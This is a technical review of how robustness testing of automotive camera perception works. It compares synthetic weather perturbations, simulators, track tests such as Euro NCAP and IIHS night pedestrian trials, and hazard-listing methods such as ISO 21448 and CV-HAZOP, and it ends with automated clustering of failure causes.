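One altered image therefore puts the near car in dense fog and the far car in light haze. The label "visibility 100 metres" would be right for a car at 30 metres, but a car at 60 metres keeps 40% of its contrast when it should keep 17%. The test is too easy at long range, where a fast car needs to detect obstacles, and somewhat too hard close up. Better programs estimate the distance of every pixel, and a driving simulator can compute it exactly, but neither necessarily includes drops on the windscreen or the glare of headlights in the fog.

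Rain software typically draws streaks over a photograph of a dry street, which leaves out the lights reflected on a wet road and the spray from other cars. A program can imitate darkness by dimming a daytime photograph, but the dimmed image keeps detail that a real camera would lose at night to sensor noise or the blur of a longer exposure. That may be why three of the detectors tested by Pettersen and Zhu failed, on average, only at 88% darkness or more. The light in a dimmed image also still comes from the sky and not from the car's headlights, so a reflective jacket, which shines only when headlights hit it, looks like any other jacket.

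### Severity levels without a unit

Lambertenghi and colleagues set their five severity levels by eye. They strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, set the maximum just below that point, and divided the range into five equal steps. Level 3 is therefore roughly three fifths of the way to the point where a person can no longer understand the scene. Nobody measured the corresponding visibility in metres.

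Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, used severity 3 of an older set of 15 distortions, which Michaelis and colleagues also applied to street scenes. They chose severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. That level is convenient for telling networks apart, but again it does not correspond to any particular weather.

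Severity levels such as 3 have no unit, so a tester can't look up how often they occur on the road. Even with carefully collected weather statistics, the tester can't weight a pass rate measured on such images to match the operating conditions.

### Whether synthetic weather predicts real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues tested how well synthetic distortions predict performance in real weather. The networks they tested assign a class to every pixel and were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images. They scored each network on distorted Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a collection of photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores.

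| Synthetic distortion | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic snow predicted well which networks would cope with real snow, although the two look different to people. Synthetic fog was a poor predictor, accounting for about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog (0.349 squared). The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness distortion in the standard software makes images brighter, not darker.

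Oddly, frost predicted real fog much better than synthetic fog did. The frost distortion lays a partly transparent photograph of ice over the image. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog affect networks in moderately similar ways. Another explanation is that a better network does better under almost any disturbance. If so, part of the overall 0.759 also reflects general quality rather than a resemblance to real weather.

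They conclude that synthetic distortions are a reliable proxy only for relative comparisons. Suppose every network scores 20 points higher in synthetic fog than in real fog. The two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, and a buyer could use the synthetic scores to pick the best network, but every published robustness figure would be 20 points too high.

### Thirty-two perturbations in two simulators

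Lambertenghi and colleagues collected 38 kinds of image perturbation from the literature. They dropped those whose images made no sense as driving scenes, such as an upside-down road, and one that was too slow to run in a simulator. They applied the remaining 32 to two driver-assistance systems. SegFormer, a network from 2021, assigned a class such as "road" or "vehicle" to every pixel of computer-generated street images. DAVE-2, a design from 2016, turned the camera image directly into steering and throttle commands to keep a simulated car in its lane.

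In each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, DAVE-2 drove ten roads at five severity levels, or 50 drives per perturbation. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. DAVE-2 completed every road on unaltered images. With perturbations, the published failure counts add up to 426 of 1,650 drives in Udacity and 244 of 1,650 in Donkey Car, counting raised and lowered colour saturation as separate perturbations. The segmentation score in the table is the average IoU over the five severity levels. The IoU on unaltered images was 0.66.

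| Perturbation | Segmentation score | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

Impulse noise and an effect that blends parts of the image did the most damage to segmentation, but impulse noise hardly affected driving. Snow barely changed segmentation but ended 35 of the 50 drives in Udacity. The segmentation and driving networks are different systems, so this comparison does not prove that an image test would mislead the developer of either one.

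The difference between the simulators is more informative, although the team trained DAVE-2 separately in each. A tester who used only Donkey Car would have called the system robust to snow. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how the simulated cars move. Udacity simulates wheel friction, while Donkey Car calculates the car's next position directly from the commands.

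Their results also allow a comparison they do not make, between fog added to finished images and fog that the graphics engine rendered as part of the scene. On the same street scenes, the same segmentation network averaged 0.56 over five levels of added fog but scored only 0.365 in rendered fog, closer to its 0.29 at the worst level of added fog. The average would therefore have greatly overestimated its performance in rendered fog. Rendered rain was nearly as harmful (0.385), and none of the 32 perturbations imitated rain.

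### Perturbations in a real car

In July 2026, the same group published *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, which tested the method on a public street. A network modelled on DAVE-2 steered a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h past parked cars on a narrow road without lane markings. While the car drove, software altered each camera image before the network received it. The team first applied 41 camera perturbations at five levels to 3,840 recorded images and measured how far the steering commands changed, then tried them on the road.

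On the road, the software had 33 milliseconds per image. Five perturbations took too long, so the road test excluded them. They included rain and fog, two of the conditions that matter most to a driver. Fog needed 288 milliseconds. With 15 of the other 36 perturbations, the car failed at one or more levels by colliding, steering too much or too little in a bend, or swerving so wildly at the start that the team abandoned the run. With the remaining 21, it completed the route at the highest level.

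| Perturbation | Average squared steering error on recorded images | Highest level passed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 1 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 5 |
| Histogram equalisation (spreads out the contrast) | 0.65 | 5 |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 2 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 2 |
| Snow | 0.21 | 5 |

The same network produced both sets of results, unlike in the simulator benchmark, so the mismatch is better evidence. A developer who ranked the perturbations by their effect on recorded images would have worried about raindrops and ignored glass blur. The network's output has no effect on the next recorded image, but on the road a small steering error changes the next camera image, and the errors can build up until the car misses a bend.

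Error on recorded images had a moderate rank correlation of 0.56 with failure on the road. The team also reports that the five worst settings on recorded images and the five worst on the road had none in common. This lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because dozens of settings tie for worst on the road and the choice of five among them is arbitrary. The ties arise because the 119 road runs, which include tests of a lidar system, were too few to allow almost any repeats, so each setting either passed or failed once.

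The table also includes two snow simulations. The car passed at the highest level of one and failed at four of the five levels of the other, so whether this network is "robust to snow" depends on which simulation the tester uses. The lidar tests had the same problem with fog. At their most severe levels, three fog simulations left the lidar system with 52%, 73% and 87% of its original detections.

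### The same car in real rain and sun

The team then drove the car in conditions that nobody had simulated. It compared the original network with a version it had trained further on altered images, alternating the two so that both had similar light and weather. Each network drove the full street three times in each condition.

| Real condition | Original network, routes completed | After training on altered images |
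|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The original network had passed with software raindrops at the highest level. With real raindrops, it failed all three runs, after 35% to 61% of the route. The comparison isn't exact because the software test used a shorter stretch of the street and only one run. But the network completed the full street three times in normal conditions, so the longer route probably doesn't explain the failures. A robustness figure based on the software raindrops would have been badly over-optimistic.

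Altered images were nevertheless useful for training. They can teach a network to tolerate disturbance in general even if they don't resemble the weather, so they are better suited to training than to measuring robustness. How much they helped is uncertain, because 12 completed drives in bad conditions only support a failure rate below about 22%, even if the drives are independent. Both networks had also trained on this street. The networks produce steering commands rather than a list of objects, so the results do not carry over directly to an object detector.

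### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Test tracks let engineers use the real camera while still controlling most of the conditions. Driving robots keep the car on its path, and satellite positioning measures the distance to the target to within about two centimetres. But a manufacturer that knows the test in advance can tune its system to it. Palao, Schram and colleagues write in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that systems optimised for narrow tests may score highly and still perform worse under small, realistic variations. Euro NCAP's test with a braking car ahead used to have four cases and now has eleven speed combinations and seven points of impact.

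About 80% of the score for frontal and lane-departure collisions now comes from a "standard range" of test cases. The manufacturer predicts the result for every cell in a grid of speeds and impact points, and Euro NCAP checks cells it picks at random. An "extended range", with higher speeds or smaller overlaps, accounts for about 10%.

The last 10% or so comes from the robustness layers, which add a variation to a standard case. Euro NCAP divides them into two groups:

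- **Decision and control:** the target moves at a different speed or points in a different direction, or a person drives the test car normally without a steering robot.
- **Perception:** the conditions include rain, fog, darkness, glare or roadside clutter, or the target looks different.

For each scenario, Euro NCAP applies one randomly chosen decision-and-control layer during the checks. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails that layer, and Euro NCAP runs the remaining checks without the layer. Manufacturers often demonstrate the perception layers with data from public roads instead. A car that failed every layer but earned every other point would still score about 90%, so a car can score highly without being robust by Euro NCAP's own definition.

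The detailed rules separate conditions that laboratories can stage from those they can't. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) sets requirements for weather and surroundings during track tests, which keep results comparable between cars. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) covers target speed, starting position, clutter, obstruction and glare for frontal collisions. One check uses a pedestrian who crosses at 8 km/h. The document has no chapter on rain, fog or clothing.

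### One camera and one radar on the track

*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, a study by the test company IDIADA and Euro NCAP, measured how the layers affect the sensors themselves. The team mounted a current production camera behind the windscreen of a saloon and a long-range radar in its grille. It then drove towards target cars with and without the layers and compared the sensors' output with the true position. For each distance range, it calculated the share of time that each sensor detected the target.

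The camera performed clearly worse in low light, detecting the target less often and making larger errors in its distance and speed. When the target car's heading (the direction it points) changed, the camera also detected fewer targets between 100 and 150 metres away and misjudged the distance of those within 100 metres. In Euro NCAP's working draft, a stationary car is turned by up to 20 degrees. Darkness had no noticeable effect on the radar, which emits its own signal, and the other layers had only small effects on it, such as an error in the sideways position of a turned car.

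The target's heading belongs to the decision-and-control group, which Euro NCAP did not intend as a test of the sensors. But a car that brakes late for a turned target may have a camera problem rather than faulty braking logic.

The study counts detections leniently when calculating its detection rate. It discards a detection only if the position is wrong by more than both 5 metres and 15% of the distance, so at 100 metres a position 14 metres off still counts. In most tests where the target crossed the car's path, neither sensor detected it early enough for the study to judge the layers.

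The larger gap is that the team tested neither weather nor changes in the target's appearance. It concludes that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control logic, without more accurate sensors. That conclusion may be right for the track layers if a radar makes up for the camera at night, but it is premature for the perception layers as a whole, because the team expects weather and appearance to have a significant effect.

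It leaves appearance untested because a target in unusual colours or clothes might no longer look like a real car or person to the sensor, and the target itself could then cause a failure.

### Pedestrian braking and reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that rates cars, drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing at night (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). The dummy wore black, white, a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The crossing was unlit or had average lighting of 10 lux or 20 lux, the level US authorities recommend.

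The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59 and the Subaru Forester in 2% of 53, which is a single run. The breakdown in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before impact. For the Honda and the Mazda with low beams it was:

| Car and street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
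|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

An average speed reduction below 100% means that at least one run ended in a collision, and 0% means that the car never slowed. Both cars therefore hit the dummy with the strips in every run, as Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025) also reported. The Honda also hit the dummy in the jacket every time. The Subaru's only collision was with the dummy in strips at 10 lux, after slowing by 82%.

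The dummy in the standard IIHS test wears a black shirt and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating with it in the earlier night test. Repeating that test with the same clothes, however many times, would not have revealed that reflective clothing could stop the car from braking. An average over all pedestrians would hardly show the failure either, although a road worker may wear reflective strips every night.

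Kidd and Spivey suspect that the two systems detected the strips as separate pieces rather than as one human shape, but they did not establish the cause. Two results count against the possibility that the dummy was partly to blame and that the cars would have recognised a real person wearing strips. The Subaru stopped for the same dummy in nearly every run, and the Mazda slowed by 84% for the black outfit at 20 lux but not at all once the strips were added.

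The test used reflective strips on black clothing, but road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow, and nobody has yet repeated the test with those colors. Each condition had at most three runs per crossing direction. Half the outfits were reflective and none of the runs took place by day, so the 84% and 88% are not estimates of how often these cars hit people at night.

Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage narrow designs, and recommend that testing organisations vary the clothing. Palao and colleagues list reflective and dark clothing as examples in their draft of the 2026 scheme. But if manufacturers use road data to demonstrate this layer, the data will reveal a failure like the Honda's only with enough recordings of people in reflective clothing at night, close to the car's path.

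### Which way each kind of test errs

Every kind of test can err in both directions:

| Test | What the tester controls | Figure too high if | Figure too low if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Every pixel | The software leaves out wet roads, drops on the windscreen or sensor noise | It adds distortions that no road produces |
| Simulator | Scene, weather and traffic | The simulated car recovers too easily from a steering error | Rendered surfaces confuse a detector trained on photographs |
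| Test track | Speed, path and street lighting | The manufacturer has tuned the system to the standard dummy | The dummy looks less like a person than real people do |
| Public road | Route and time of day | Engineers drive mostly in good weather | They seek out bad weather and don't correct for it |

Tests with altered weather seem more likely to overestimate robustness than to underestimate it, because most of what the software leaves out would make detection harder. Crude effects, such as the snowflakes that stopped the Passat at level 2, are exceptions. Overestimation is also the greater risk in track tests, because a manufacturer has every reason to fix failures with the standard dummy and may never learn of other failures.

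Control over the test conditions is most useful when a developer compares two versions of the same detector. Both versions get the same altered images, so an error in the simulated fog affects both, and much of it cancels out. The error doesn't cancel out in an absolute figure, such as the share of pedestrians the system detects in fog, so realism matters more than repeatability there.

Only on public roads are the conditions certain to be real, but the events that matter are rare there. A test engineer may drive for months without a road worker stepping in front of the car at night. Crash statistics cover far more driving, while official investigations examine single crashes in more depth. According to IIHS, automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. That agrees with the poor night results on the track, although the statistics can't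 separate the camera's effect from that of the rest of the system.

A tester can use a small set of real images to match the software's severity levels to real conditions. Suppose a detector finds 70% of the cars in photographs taken at a measured visibility of 150 metres. On similar clear scenes with software fog added, it finds 78% at level 2, 70% at level 3 and 52% at level 4. For this detector, level 3 is about as hard as 150 metres of visibility, and the tester can apply that level to thousands of other scenes. Another detector needs its own comparison, because synthetic fog is a poor guide to how networks differ in real fog. The same detector needs a new comparison after each round of training, because one trained on the software fog may pass level 3 easily and still miss the same cars at 150 metres.

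## Listing possible failure causes before testing

The standard IIHS dummy wears no reflective strips, so the Honda's failure stayed hidden until somebody thought of adding them. Failure cause analysis identifies the conditions and system weaknesses that cause failures. It can begin before any failure has been observed, by listing everything that might go wrong.

### The causal chain of ISO 21448

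A camera system can cause a crash even when every part of it works as designed. Carmakers use the standard ISO 26262 to deal with defects such as a broken cable or a software bug. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any defect. It applies to emergency braking and to all levels of driving automation. The British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is current but under review.

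The standard describes a chain that starts with a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes a weakness of the system and leads to a failure. With a low sun behind a stationary car, the chain might look like this:

| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The sun stands low behind the stationary car and shines into the camera |
| Functional insufficiency (the weakness) | The camera can't capture the bright sky and the car's dark rear in one image, and the detector has learned from few backlit cars |
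| Output insufficiency (the wrong output) | The list of objects omits the car |
| Hazardous behaviour | The vehicle doesn't brake |
| Harm | The vehicle hits the car because the driver doesn't brake in time either |

The weakness can also be in the specification. If it doesn't require the system to work when the vehicle is driving toward the sun, the camera may meet all its requirements and still fail to detect a car.

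This chain of events can stop at any step. A radar may detect the car that the camera missed, or the driver may brake. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) describe a network that misreads an unfamiliar sign requiring drivers to stop. If it mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, the output is wrong but the vehicle still stops. They also note that different triggering conditions can produce the same wrong output and need different remedies. For example, more training images of backlit cars might help with the low sun but would do little for fog.

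The links are not always independent. ISO gives the example of a motorway assistant with a second camera that monitors the driver. Harm occurs only if one condition makes the car steer wrongly, the driver is inattentive, and another condition stops the second camera from detecting this. A low sun can dazzle the camera and the driver at once, so the probabilities of such events can't simply be multiplied. Suppose the system misses the car on one in 100 approaches into the sun, and drivers normally fail to step in one time in 50. Multiplying gives one crash in 5,000 approaches, but if the sun makes drivers fail one time in five, the rate is one in 500.

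### Guide words for computer vision

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to identify triggering conditions. One way to do so is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which engineers systematically ask how a plant could deviate from its design. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) collects papers in which Zendel's team at the Austrian Institute of Technology applied HAZOP to computer vision. The team preferred it to fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes, because a HAZOP requires little initial knowledge of the system.

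CV-HAZOP works as follows:

1. Divide vision into stages. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches the observer, which is the camera. An algorithm then processes the image. Information can get lost at every stage.
2. List the parameters of each stage. For the medium, these are transparency, colour, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles.
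3. Combine each parameter with each of 17 guide words, such as "no", "more" or "faster".
4. Write down what the combination could mean, what would follow for the image, and an example.
5. Compare the experts' results, merge duplicates and give each entry a number.

These examples show how the guide words prompt ideas:

| Guide word | Parameter | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No | Texture of an object | Nothing on the surface to match or recognise |
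| More | Intensity of a light source | Overexposed objects |
| Less | Transparency of the medium | Fog hides distant objects |
| As well as | Reflectance of an object | The surface is partly shiny and partly dull |
| Faster | Particles in the medium | Blurred streaks cover the scene |

The team counted objects and the relations between objects as separate stages, and split the camera into optics and electronics. That made seven stages with 52 parameters, and $52 \times 17 = 884$ combinations. Some combinations had no sensible meaning, while others had several, and the experts ended up with 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts worked on the list for a year. The online version has since grown to 1,470 entries.

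### Turning two entries into test values

An entry in the list names a hazard but gives no numbers. BSI describes the next step as finding test cases for the identified weaknesses and their triggering conditions. The engineer has to choose the numerical values.

For the low sun, the engineer combines "behind" with the position of the light source, which gives a dark car with glare around its outline. The engineer can set the distance to the dry-road stopping distance at 30 mph, 25.84 metres. At that distance, a car 1.8 metres wide spans about 4 degrees of the camera's view. If glare can hide the car when the sun is up to 5 degrees to either side, the failure region is 10 degrees wide, and steps of 5 degrees are sure to hit it. Nine sun directions from −20 to +20 degrees, combined with sun heights of 1, 5, 10 and 20 degrees, make 36 tests. Repeating them at the wet-road stopping distance of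 50.72 metres makes 72. In Central Europe the spring sun takes only about an hour to climb from the horizon to 10 degrees, so the engineer would have to run most of these tests in a simulator.

The second entry combines "less" with the transparency of the medium, which gives fog. Here the engineer can use the fog formula from the section on altered images, $t = e^{-3d/V}$, and solve it for the visibility $V$ at which a share $t$ of the contrast remains at distance $d$:

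$$V = \frac{-3d}{\ln t}$$

For a car at 25.84 metres, this gives:

| Contrast that remains | Visibility to test |
|---|---|
| 80% | 347 m |
| 60% | 152 m |
| 40% | 85 m |
| 20% | 48 m |
| 5% | 26 m |

Equal steps in visibility would be a worse choice. At visibilities of 350, 270, 190, 110 and 30 metres, the car keeps 80%, 75%, 66%, 49% and 8% of its contrast. Four of these five tests are fairly easy, and none falls between 49% and 8%, where the detector may well start to fail.

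### Data sets and stereo algorithms in 2017

Zendel's team published two studies in 2017 that compared existing data sets with the checklist. Both concerned stereo vision, in which software matches points between the images from two cameras and uses the shift between them to calculate distance. The algorithms are now outdated, but the studies are still useful as tests of the method.

For the first study, six experts went through the 947 entries and judged 289 relevant to stereo vision. They discarded 552 as not applicable and could not decide on the other 106 from the images alone. They then looked for at least one example of each relevant hazard in three data sets:

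| Data set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Most of the hazards found in the three test sets involved too much or too little light, surfaces without texture, or partly hidden objects. Many effects of the air, the sensor, or several light sources combined were missing from all three sets.

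For the second study, the team condensed the checklist to 117 more specific hazards and examined five image collections. No collection contained more than 16 of these hazards, and all five together contained 48. Fifty hazards did not appear in any collection. A car will eventually encounter some of them, such as dried mud on a lens or a camera slightly out of focus. The list also includes unlikely situations, such as a car between two facing mirrors.

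KITTI's share fell from 26% in the first study to 12% in the second, even though the second also included a newer KITTI set. The second study merged duplicates and required each hazard to affect a large enough part of the image. The share therefore depends heavily on how someone divides the list. A manufacturer could improve its score by splitting the hazards already in its data into finer entries.

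The first study also tested whether the hazards made stereo vision harder. The experts outlined the hazardous areas, and the team counted the pixels for which an algorithm's calculated shift was missing or wrong by at least two pixels. In all 18 combinations of six algorithms and three data sets, the share of these pixels was higher in the hazardous areas than in the whole image. It was 1.07 to 2.31 times as high, and 1.6 times as high on average. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. The difference was statistically significant for every algorithm except the newest.

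This shows that experts can recognise difficult parts of an image, but whether the guide words helped them is unknown, because no second group of experts did the same job without the checklist. Any stereo researcher would have named a blank wall as a problem, since matching needs texture. The KITTI results are also less reliable than the others, because only 37% of the pixels in KITTI's hazardous areas had a measured distance to compare with.

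### WildDash and WildDash2

The team later used the checklist to build new data sets. WildDash (2018) consists of frames from dashcam videos, chosen because they show hazards. The team sorted these hazards into ten groups, and each frame is labeled "none", "low" or "high" for each group. The benchmark has 156 images, including 15 that lie outside the system's task, such as a picture of an aquarium. For these 15, the best answer is usually to report that the image is invalid.

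A network that assigns a class to every pixel was trained on Cityscapes, which contains mostly German street scenes. It scored 63.8 points on Cityscapes and 15.4 on WildDash. Another network scored 29.8 on WildDash after training on Mapillary Vistas, a larger collection from around the world. Anyone who judged the first network by its Cityscapes score would have greatly overestimated it. The hazards in WildDash explain only part of the gap, because WildDash also includes images from unfamiliar countries and cameras.

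WildDash2 (2022) has 5,032 images. For both data sets, the team calculated how much of its score a network lost as a hazard became more severe:

| Hazard | Loss, WildDash (2018) | Loss, WildDash2 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 47% | 16% |
| Underexposure | 34% | 28% |
| Own bonnet in view | 32% | 9% |
| Blur | 17% | 23% |
| Dirt, drops or reflections on the windscreen | 12% | 29% |
| Covered or altered road surface | 8% | 47% |
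| Fog, rain or snow in the air | 3% | 30% |

Of the seven hazards in the table, fog and rain harmed performance least in 2018 and most in 2022. An engineer who had used the 2018 results to decide which hazards to test would have put these two last. The 2018 and 2022 networks had both trained on Mapillary Vistas, but they had different tasks and the team scored them differently. Chance probably played a part too, since the 2018 benchmark had few images per hazard and grouped heavy rain with light snowfall.

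The losses also changed after further training that included WildDash2 images, falling from 30% to 15% for fog, rain and snow, and from 47% to 21% for altered road surfaces. A hazard list can stay the same for years, but developers have to measure each hazard's effect again for every new version of a network.

### A grid of 108 situations

CV-HAZOP covers everything from the light source to the algorithm, while Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the camera in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. They start from an existing list of 30 noise factors (influences that degrade a camera's output) in five groups: differences between new cameras, ageing, usage, environment, and interaction with the rest of the vehicle.

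Experts first remove factors that don't change the content of an image, such as those that only lower the frame rate. They give each remaining factor two or three states and group factors that tend to occur together. Software can then list all combinations within each group, and each combination becomes part of a safety requirement. For example, the system must detect pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away, and locate them correctly, when the lens has light scratches but the camera is otherwise in order.

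The usage group has six factors:

| Factor | States |
|---|---|
| Camera out of place | No, yes |
| Vehicle impact | No, yes |
| Chemicals or contaminants | No, yes |
| Changed vehicle dynamics settings | No, yes |
| Obstruction | None, low, high |
| Lens scratches | None, low, high |

These states allow $2^4 \times 3^2 = 144$ combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues remove those they consider contradictory, which leaves 108. A single rule that an impact always moves the camera would have this effect, because it excludes the quarter of combinations in which there is an impact but the camera is still in place. They also link scratches to obstructions and vehicle settings to a misplaced camera. If these links were strict rules too, only 70 combinations would remain. The size of the grid therefore depends on whether linked causes are assumed to occur together always or only often.

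The states need better definitions as well. The paper suggests calling lens scratches "high" if they impair object detection. A requirement to detect pedestrians despite "high" scratches would then apply only where the system, by definition, detects objects badly. Defining the states by the scratched share of the lens surface would avoid this.

The other four grids have 72, 36, 12 and 24 combinations, bringing the total for all five to 252. Each grid combines only factors from its own group. Lens scratches are in the usage group and sensor overexposure is in the environment group, so none of the 252 combinations includes a scratched lens in low sun. This is a serious omission because scratches scatter sunlight across the image. Combining all five grids would include such cases but produce about 81 million combinations. A pairwise test set could cover every pair of states with a few dozen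 tests, though it might miss a failure that occurs only when the windscreen is also distorted.

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical situations to future work. Their position paper contains no experiment, and its expert judgements are illustrations. Its table of noise factors also omits fog and rain, so a manufacturer would need a second list for weather.

### Whether 100 kilometres can replace a million

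Zendel and colleagues claim that their checklist lets them "systematically select the right 100 km" instead of driving a million kilometres to test an algorithm.

The claim is plausible for finding a known kind of weakness. Suppose a car meets a stationary vehicle in front of a low sun once every 100,000 kilometres. The chance of meeting one in 100 kilometres of ordinary driving is 0.1%, but an engineer whose list of possible failure causes includes this scene can stage it in an afternoon.

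For estimating how often the system fails, the claim requires much more. Let $h$ be the share of driving that involves a listed hazard, $\lambda_h$ the number of failures per kilometre in that share, and $\lambda_0$ the number per kilometre elsewhere. The overall failure rate is

$$\lambda = h\,\lambda_h + (1-h)\,\lambda_0$$

By the rule of three, a million independent kilometres without a failure support a failure rate below 3 per million kilometres. A hundred hazardous kilometres without a failure only support a failure rate in hazardous conditions, $\lambda_h$, below 3 per 100 kilometres. This gives the same overall bound only if hazardous kilometres make up no more than one ten-thousandth of all driving and the system never fails on the rest.

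Darkness, rain and glare are far more common than that. If the listed hazards affect 10% of driving, the 100 kilometres only show that the overall failure rate is below 3 per 1,000 kilometres. Matching the million kilometres would take 100,000 hazardous kilometres. The list would still save up to 90% of the driving, which is useful, but the claim implies a saving of 99.99%. The checklist also contains no frequencies, so the tester has to find $h$ elsewhere.

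In the second 2017 study, the team examined how few images a test needs by comparing stereo algorithms on 13 hazardous frames from Sintel, a set of 1,064 images from an animated film. These frames separated the algorithms about as well as 13 randomly chosen ones. The hazardous frames had the advantage of also suggesting why an algorithm failed, but the experiment gives no sign that the checklist reduced the number of images needed. Ranking algorithms is also easier than estimating a failure rate.

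### Hazards missing from the list

The rate $\lambda_0$ includes failures from every hazard the experts did not think of. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when many of the data sets were made. A detector trained on those data would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian, although a scooter moves much faster. They also argue that nobody can specify an operating domain in full detail. ISO acknowledges this and has separate clauses for known scenarios, unknown scenarios and monitoring after the sale.

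The choice of experts also affects which hazards are listed. At least three people worked on each stage of CV-HAZOP, but they came from computer vision and safety engineering. A road worker or a driving instructor might have added other hazards.

A team can estimate how many hazards it has missed if its members first list them separately. Suppose one expert lists 60 hazards and another lists 50, with 30 on both lists. The second expert has found half of the first one's hazards. If she has also found half of all hazards, there are about 100 in total. Together the two have listed 80, so about 20 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

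A listed hazard can still go untested. One CV-HAZOP entry from 2017 or earlier describes an object that is hard to recognise because it has both shiny and dull surfaces. Black clothing with reflective strips fits that description, and two cars from 2023 failed in the IIHS tests that used it. But the entry was one of more than 900, and its example mentions only glare. Someone would have had to connect it with a pedestrian at night and consider it important enough for a track test.

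Some weaknesses are hard to anticipate because they have little to do with what people find difficult to see. The invented detector in the section on test values missed a grey car at fog intensities from 0.32 to 0.38 but found it again in somewhat denser fog. An expert would list fog as a hazard but would have no reason to single out that range. The entry for incomplete models in CV-HAZOP's algorithm stage covers such cases in principle, but an engineer can't use it to work out which fog intensities to test.

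## Finding the causes of observed failures

Test results can reveal a weakness that no expert listed in advance. After a large test, a developer may have several thousand images in which the detector missed objects, but not know why it missed them. The developer has to find out what the failures have in common, and then whether that common feature causes them.

The folder alone can mislead because it contains no successes. Suppose 70% of the failed images were taken at night. If 40% of all test images were taken at night, the failure rate at night is 3.5 times the daytime rate:

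$$\frac{0.70/0.40}{0.30/0.60} = 3.5$$

If night images make up 70% of the failures and 70% of the whole test set, the failure rate is the same by day and at night. The developer therefore needs a sample of the successes as well as the failures.

### Grouping failures by the network's internal responses

A person who sorts the folder by eye will group images that look alike, but two similar images may fail for different reasons. Fahmy (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair*, a dissertation from the University of Luxembourg, groups failed images automatically and calls the groups root cause clusters. One of the methods, HUDD, uses the network's internal responses:

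1. Run the network on the test images and keep those it gets wrong.
2. For each failed image, calculate how much each neuron contributed to the output. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. If 80% of a neuron's input came from one neuron and 20% from another, they receive its relevance in the same ratio. The result is a heatmap.
3. Group the images with similar heatmaps. To choose the number of groups, look for the point where adding another would hardly make the existing ones more uniform.
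4. Look at some images from each group and name what they share.
5. Pick new images that resemble the groups and retrain the network with them.

In one example, a heatmap showed that the person's mouth had a large influence on a network's estimate of head position. If a hand covered the mouth in every image of a cluster, the engineer would have a candidate cause of the failures.

Fahmy evaluated HUDD and related methods on seven automotive networks chosen with the company IEE. Several of the networks analyse faces, for example to estimate where a person is looking. Images of faces are probably easier to cluster than street scenes, where a missed pedestrian may fill only a small part of the image.

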